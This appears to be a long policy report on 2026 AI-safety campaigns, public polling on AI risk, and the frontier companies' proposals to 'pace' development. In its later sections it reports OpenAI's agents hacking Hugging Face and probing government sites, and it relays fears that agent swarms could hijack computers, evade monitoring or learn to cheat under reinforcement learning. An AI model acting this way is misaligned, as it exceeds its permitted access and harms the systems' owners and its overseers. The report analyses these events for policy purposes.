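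Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for it:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
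- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of those who would misuse it.

None of these would prohibit superintelligence. Still, the 70 parliamentarians had asked Burnham in September to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement, so ControlAI made a "plausible contribution" to his decision. Other explanations are also strong. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted commentators who pointed to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that many of the prime minister's principles had appeared two weeks earlier in a report by the business committee, which Byrne chairs.

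A few days after Burnham's statement, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a domestic law. He said no single country could control technology that companies were developing in the United States and China. If Britain forced those companies to accept independent tests, it might lose access to their best models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He said that regulating with "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

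Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry about access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU, compared with 7 per cent in Britain. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so most of the delay there must have had other causes. The gap of four percentage points suggests that a law would reduce access, but only modestly. Reynolds has a stronger case when he says that a British law could not stop superintelligence elsewhere. ControlAI agrees, which is why its bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

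| ControlAI's goal | Grade | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | Not met | Labour has not introduced the law it promised |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Not met | The government rejected them |
| British ban on superintelligence | Not met | Sobel's bill lacks government support |
| Worldwide ban on superintelligence | Not met | Burnham wants an agreement on human control, without a ban |
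| "Concrete policy change" in Britain during 2026 | Too early to say | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with its AI clause, could still pass before the year ends |

### The same method in Canada

ControlAI's only employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. That is about 11 a month, compared with three or four for each person working on the British campaign. Cold approaches work in more than one parliament, and they may have become easier now that ControlAI can point to its British supporters.

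Canadian parliamentarians also held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). ControlAI says its work led to the hearings. The choice of witnesses makes it plausible that the group contributed, but no Canadian committee appears to have confirmed ControlAI's claim.

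Canadian politicians have shown in meetings and hearings that they are willing to listen, but this doesn't mean that half of them would sign a statement. ControlAI has now started a Canadian campaign for a ban on superintelligence, and supporting a ban would commit politicians to more than signing the British statement did.

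## Whether the public became more worried, and why

ControlAI tries to persuade politicians a few at a time, but most of the other campaigns, including PauseAI's and MIRI's, also hoped to persuade voters. Americans became more worried about AI after 2022, though how much depends on what pollsters measure. They can measure general concern about AI, belief that it could cause human extinction, or salience, which is how important people think AI is compared with other issues. A voter can believe that AI might kill everyone and still care more about the price of petrol. Our World in Data notes that comparable polling on AI over many years is rare, so the evidence comes mainly from a few pollsters who kept asking the same question.

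### General concern since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. They surveyed 5,835 adults in spring 2024 (Gallup, 2024) and 3,007 in May 2025 (Gallup, 2025). The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, soon after FLI's letter, and about 1,100 people in each later survey.

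| Year | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% (November) | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% (December) | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% (August) | 40% | 46% (April) |
| 2024 | 51% (August) | 31% (spring) | 36% (late November) |
| 2025 | 50% (June) | 31% (May) | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 39% | 45% (early April) |

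Pew's figure rose by 14 points in under eight months. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people had yet to hear of it. Before the next survey ended in August 2023, ChatGPT had spread widely, OpenAI had released GPT-4, FLI had published its letter and the Center for AI Safety its statement on extinction. Pew ran no survey in between, so nobody can use its figures to separate these causes. The letter and the statement made a "plausible contribution", but ChatGPT alone would probably have worried a lot of people. (Pew changed its wording after 2021, but the December 2022 survey already used the current version, so the change cannot explain the jump.)

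The years after 2023 are a better test of the campaigns, because the campaigns had much more money and staff by then, and MIRI published its book in September 2025. Yet Pew's figure stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, and Gallup's fell by nine points in the first year. Concern might have fallen further without the campaigns, but there is no good evidence for that.

Some polls did show worry rising again in 2025 and 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, almost back to its 2023 level. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports on a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

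MIRI's book came out between the two Quinnipiac polls, so it could in principle have caused some of the rise between them. YouGov asked a similar question more often, which makes the rise easier to date. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. In spring 2026 it was 46 per cent (YouGov 2026). So in YouGov's polls, the rise came before the book appeared, and opinion did not worsen in the seven months after it.

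Pew's figure may not reflect the second rise because people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 can't choose a more worried answer, however angry they have become since.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys of mostly the same people. In February and March 2026, 42 per cent of 1,330 adults expected AI to be bad for the country. In June and July, 39 per cent of 1,320 did, a difference small enough to be chance. FLI had launched its US campaign in February, and any effect it had on general concern in its first months was too small for this survey to detect. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, too early to show much of the reaction to the Hugging Face hack.

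Other surveys also suggest modest change. King's College London (2026) reported that 52 per cent of British adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48 per cent in October 2023. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans had mixed views of AI, with patterns similar to those in their 2022 study.

### Concern about extinction

In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that covered the survey. The new campaign groups had been working for well over a year by then. Concern rose again in 2025, and by early April 2026 it was at 45 per cent. The share who were "very concerned" was 19 per cent in the first survey and 18 per cent in the 2026 one.

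The recovery does not fit the book's timing. YouGov's smaller samples have a margin of error of about four points, so a change between two of them must be nearly six points to be distinguishable from chance. The rise from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025 is just large enough, but it happened before the book came out. The later change from 43 to 45 per cent is too small. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, which does fit the timing of the rise, but Americans were becoming gloomier about AI's effect on society in general at that time, so a single scenario about superintelligence is unlikely to be the main reason.

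YouGov has no figure from before FLI's letter, so the letter and the publicity around it may have pushed concern up to 46 per cent, or concern may already have been that high. If the letter did raise it, much of the effect had worn off by late 2024.

Some people may also say they are "concerned" because extinction would be terrible, without thinking it at all likely. In a second YouGov poll, of 1,000 adult US citizens in April 2023, AI ranked fifth for concern among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, the same share about world war, and 25 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9 to 16 per cent included AI or robots.

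More Americans are very concerned about some other AI harms than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63 per cent were very concerned about deepfakes and 57 per cent about a decline in human oversight of decisions, compared with 18 per cent about extinction.

### How much the wording matters

Campaigners can find polls to support very different claims about how much the public fears AI. In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Three years later, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Most of the difference comes from the wording, because the first question was about what AI could do and the second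 was about what it was likely to do.

Polls on this subject commissioned by advocates resemble independent ones when the questions are similar, though advocates' polls deserve suspicion. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules, and the polling group Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in October 2026. Between 60 and 65 per cent in each state agreed that AI could eventually put humanity's survival at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). That is close to the 61 per cent in the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, though that poll covered the whole country and its question referred to civilisation instead of survival.

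The table compares these results with those from Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* (2026), a survey of 1,004 registered voters, and with figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

| What people agreed with | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten civilisation | May 2023 | 61% | Reuters |
| AI could eventually put humanity's survival at risk | October 2026 | 60–65% | Common Dreams |
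| It is likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | September 2026 | 64% | Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting Shor |
| Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans | February–March 2026 | 52% | Fox News |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | March–April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |

Pew's June 2026 and YouGov's spring surveys both came before the Hugging Face hack, so they cannot show whether it changed opinion. As a rough substitute, the first three rows of the table show that about as many people thought AI could threaten humanity in autumn 2026 as in May 2023. The questions and samples are not identical, but a large change in belief after the summer should have been visible.

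Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In a September 2026 poll of 37 swing districts by the Cook Political Report, 64 per cent of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 31 per cent were more excited, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. In June, Pew found 52 per cent more concerned and 9 per cent more excited, while 37 per cent chose "equally concerned and excited". Cook seems to have offered no middle option, since its two answers add up to 95 per cent. If swing-district voters resemble other Americans, most of Pew's middle group lean towards excitement when they have to choose. Because the options seem to have differed, Cook's 64 per cent is not evidence that concern rose from Pew's 52.

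Sponsors probably have more influence over what pollsters ask and which results get publicity than over the answers. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, paid for a survey which found that limits on AI and protection for copyright were more popular than leading China in technology. The campaign called this a "vote-moving issue" (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). But support for a policy is weak evidence that it will change anyone's vote.

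Questions about speed give equally varied results. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 59 per cent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In another poll in September, after the hack, half of voters said it was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes a third poll that autumn, in which nearly 80 per cent favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Because these were different polls, the gaps between their results do not show that public opinion shifted during the year.

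### Salience before and after September 2026

Until the summer of 2026, very few Americans treated AI as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters put it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two. Based on these rounded figures, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

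Jain argues that the danger of AI stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. This is a serious problem for campaigns that expect people to demand action once they understand the danger. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make the issue more important to voters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month.

A Fox News (2026) poll from March also found that AI concerned most voters but was not their top priority. Two-thirds were extremely or very concerned about AI, more than before and the same share as for a possible Iranian nuclear bomb, but 86 per cent were that concerned about inflation and 81 per cent about healthcare.

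Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), ranks issues by importance to voters. In its January 2026 survey of 8,559 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year. In September Shor said that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, and that it now ranked 22nd, roughly level with crime.

In Shor's update, AI had moved up seven places since January but was still in the lower half of the list. Much of the rise came within days, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The posts that Mowshowitz quotes include neither the question nor the sample size, so the weekly comparison is less certain than the January ranking. A rise measured during a week of heavy news coverage may also fade when there is less coverage.

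News coverage of the same firm's polling could make AI seem much more important to voters. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported in spring 2026 that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. That is consistent with AI ranking in the twenties among voters' concerns, because those three issues also ranked low when voters were worried about prices.

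The timing suggests that events, rather than steady campaigning, raised the issue's salience, since no campaign's budget or output grew sharply in the second week of September. The campaigns may still have affected how people understood the events by giving journalists and politicians an explanation for them, but a salience ranking cannot measure that.

The goal of raising public concern is best graded "partly met". People are more concerned about AI in general than they were before ChatGPT, and the issue has become much more salient. But concern about extinction, the danger that MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI most wanted people to understand, was no higher in April 2026 than in April 2023.

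### Testing the messages directly

Polls over time can show that opinion changed after a campaign, but not that the campaign caused the change. A randomised experiment can test whether a message changes opinion, because chance alone decides who sees it. YouGov ran a small experiment of this kind in April 2023, using FLI's letter.

YouGov asked each of its 1,000 respondents whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, using one of three versions of the question. The first version included no background. In the second, YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". In the third, it also gave critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

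| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| The letter's warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

Support for a pause was four points higher among people shown the letter's warning. With only about 330 people in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance, and the real effect may have been zero or somewhat larger than four points. The critics' reply made almost no difference. Most people seem to have already had a view of a pause, or to have formed one from the words "six-month pause" alone.

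YouGov's two April surveys also allow a looser comparison. In the large survey, people read about the pause and the letter's fears before saying how concerned they were about extinction. In the smaller one, they answered the extinction question first, and YouGov did not ask beforehand whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In both surveys, 46 per cent were concerned. A sentence of warning just before the question apparently made little difference, although YouGov also changed several other things and did not assign people to the two surveys at random.

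The smaller survey also found that only 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction caused by AI, even though extinction in general includes extinction caused by AI. YouGov explains that mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to say they are worried. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. That was four points below the AI figure a few weeks later, a difference within the margin of error.

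One sentence in a survey exposes people to a message much less than an article or a book does. The Existential Risk Observatory, an awareness-raising group, has tested whole media items, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, and reported encouraging results for that article. Such tests probably show a message's effect at its strongest, because participants have agreed to read the item and see no competing news. Changing an answer on a questionnaire is also much easier than keeping someone worried for a year. YouGov's extinction figure fell ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, which suggests that even a burst of worldwide publicity may not keep people worried that long.

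### Jobs, data centres, children and chatbots

Fear of job losses is the strongest rival explanation for the rise in general concern in 2025 and 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 56 to 70 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Over the same months, Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life rose by 11 points. Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026.

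Gallup's figures by age also suggest that worry about jobs mattered more than warnings about extinction. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent in a year, the largest rise of any age group. The share of them who expected fewer jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent, also the largest rise. Pew Research Center (2026), using the same June survey as its main series, also found that young adults' concern about AI had kept rising. If people were responding mainly to warnings about extinction, there would be no particular reason for both of Gallup's increases to be largest in the generation now looking for its first jobs.

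The jobs explanation is incomplete, however. In 2023 and 2024, Gallup found that about three-quarters of Americans already expected AI to cause job losses, yet the share who thought it did more harm than good was falling. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, only 2 per cent said they had lost work or pay because of AI, and 74 per cent knew nobody who had. The share of workers worried about their own jobs or pay has stayed between 34 and 36 per cent since July 2023. But half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to a survey of 4,531 adults covered in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household* (2026).

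YouGov (2026) found no significant change in expectations of job losses between September 2025 and February 2026. Expected job losses therefore explain the longer trend in worry better than they explain the change in any particular month.

Opinion has changed fastest on data centres. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months, with a similar result among people interviewed both times. But those people did not become more negative about AI's effect on the country. Opposition to data centres can therefore grow without opposition to AI in general growing too, probably because many opponents are thinking about their electricity bills. In the poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent named blackouts and 21 per cent named job losses.

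Worries about AI and the cost of living may merge over time. Blue Rose found that voters see the two as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Safety campaigners might welcome such voters as allies, but cheaper electricity would satisfy many of those voters.

In summer 2026, 61 per cent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be bad for children's safety online, compared with 58 per cent for employment. Of the 13 areas in the survey, only privacy had a higher share, at 69 per cent. Fear for children is a plausible cause of the rise in general concern, but Annenberg asked about it only once, so there is no way to tell whether the two grew together.

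The effect of direct experience with AI on public worry is harder to determine. About half of American adults now use chatbots, many more than in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. General concern did not fall as chatbot use spread, which suggests that using AI does not simply make people like it. Much of the gap may exist because people who dislike AI avoid it.

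YouGov's smaller survey of April 2023 found the opposite pattern for concern about extinction. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 per cent were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. People may also have found the danger easier to believe once they had seen what the technology could do. If so, the AI companies' products caused some of the concern that campaigners were trying to raise.

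## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". AI rose rapidly among American voters' concerns that week. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by 14 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed his call to slow down. Campaigners had wanted to hear this since 2023, but the companies had begun to change their position in July and were offering much less than a pause.

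### From the Hugging Face hack to Amodei's essay

In late July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On a podcast released on 28 July, Altman said he had felt the incident "very viscerally" and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare (ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026).

The same day, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with more than 1,100 signatures, including Amodei's. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for one yet, as Shivam explained in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Zvi Mowshowitz thought that not calling for a slowdown yet, and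 using "pacing" instead of older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown", helped to attract signatures (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Coxon wrote much more bluntly that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Understanding AI reported that his post had more than 170 million views within about a week and that CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent.

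In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face hack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better behaved but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

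### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competition law may forbid some of this, so they would need help from governments.
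3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. This could include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's essay, unlike FLI's 2023 letter and PauseAI's proposal, set no threshold above which training should stop, and he expected that "progress will still seem fast". A company could follow such a plan and still release a better model every few months. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had slowed down, because they do not know how fast it would otherwise have moved.

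Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability. MIRI thinks the research will take far longer and that training would therefore return to full speed before the problem was solved.

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the argument about authoritarian states seems to assume America would pause alone. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei disagrees with the campaigners about what is possible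 or about what is right.

### Replies from rivals and governments

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The next day he added that companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but his support is a poor guide to what he will do, since he signed FLI's letter in 2023 and announced his own AI company four months later. Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for an industry standards body. The body would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Rishabh Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026).

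David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked why the companies needed the government, since nothing was stopping them from slowing down. He thought demanding their preferred rules in exchange for slowing down would look like "blackmail".

Trump said the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported. China dismissed the American executives' warnings as "fearmongering". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps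 to pace AI development* notes. In his third step, he is therefore seeking China's cooperation while trying to preserve America's lead.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At the signing Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Each company promised four layers of oversight, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump later called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on the speed of development.

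### Did any company slow down?

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, the first time before Coxon resigned. After the Hugging Face hack and early signs that its new model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.) OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller ones continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

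OpenAI's second pause came in September, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI later said that stopping had a "real competitive cost". These pauses are closer to FLI's 2023 request than anything OpenAI did at the time. But FLI wanted all the leading developers to stop together, while OpenAI stopped alone and chose when to resume.

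On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

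Amodei considered a delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is short compared with the year or two he hoped to gain. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In one week of July, Anthropic used only 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A comparable figure for early 2027 would help to show whether the company's priorities have changed.

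AI companies continued to develop new models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it postponed the general release of some other advanced models. By late November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, estimated that month that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Most of the period METR studied came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate cannot show whether pacing has worked. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have to halve its rate of progress to return to the earlier pace.

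METR made this estimate with the access Amodei had promised. By 15 October, six of its staff had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

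These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and Mowshowitz noted that the missing material included an analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. Evaluators can see a good deal inside Anthropic, but the public still needs the company's permission to read some of the most important evidence.

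| Step in Amodei's plan | Grade | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Partly met | METR works inside Anthropic with some limits; the accord promises outside auditors at five other companies |
| Democratic coordination | Not met | The companies agreed to meet about standards, but they have no common limit on progress |
| Global coordination | Not met | The United States and China have a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit on progress |

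### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

The argument over a common limit began on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing one on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores mean better predictions. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they were better at monitoring their models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

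Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea on 30 November. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became intelligent enough, so the industry should limit how far AI surpasses people and raise that limit as safeguards improve (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

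Altman's proposal is closer than Amodei's original plan to what campaigners want, because a developer that reached the limit would have to stop until it met a condition. FLI's 2025 statement had also made superintelligence conditional on safety, though it added public consent as a second condition. But Altman called his proposal a "high-level idea", and the companies have not agreed where the first limit should be.

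Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity would be a poor speed limit because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. He compared several models on an index of general ability, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149.

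OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's point. As Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

Kaplan feared that a limit based on computing power would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat. He preferred a combination of ability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, evaluators inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so a limit based on computing power could also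 miss some of the most capable systems.

### Why the companies changed their position

Amodei's explanation is that the models changed. He wrote that in 2023 nobody could say what to do with the extra time, and that studying the alignment of such weak models was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

The order of events partly supports him. Altman's remarks on pacing, the employees' statement and OpenAI's first pause all came after the Hugging Face hack and before Coxon's resignation. On 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki wrote that the industry would have to coordinate a slowdown if safety work could not keep up. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published his essay, but he cannot have started the change.

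Amodei's account of 2023 is less convincing. FLI's letter did call for using the extra time to write shared safety protocols and arrange outside audits. Neither required very capable models. When Anthropic finally invited evaluators in, the two sides spent weeks negotiating what the evaluators could publish. Companies could have negotiated those terms in 2023, while the models were still fairly harmless.

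Critics saw commercial motives in the calls. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that their reasons were purely altruistic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a few dominant firms wanted to bend competition rules and set terms for everyone else, and called them "a cartel by any other name". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued days before the essay that AI companies talked about security because they planned to sell security products. Some readers thought Amodei was advertising Anthropic before it sold shares to the public.

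The critics also have commercial interests, since Cohere competes with the leading companies and a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Gomez's argument is the most serious. Alberto points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of their competitors, and a common speed limit could protect their lead. But that does not explain why OpenAI paused alone, or why it published perplexity figures that help competitors judge its progress. OpenAI and Anthropic may sincerely fear their own models and also prefer a remedy that suits their business.

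There is little direct evidence that campaigners changed the companies' minds. Amodei mentioned the 2023 call for a pause only to say it had come too early, and he had worked on AI risk since 2016, before any of the new campaign groups existed. The case that campaigners helped spread Coxon's message is stronger.

### Why Coxon's resignation spread

The researchers William Saunders and Mrinank Sharma had also resigned with similar warnings, but drew far less attention. Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions. Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril".

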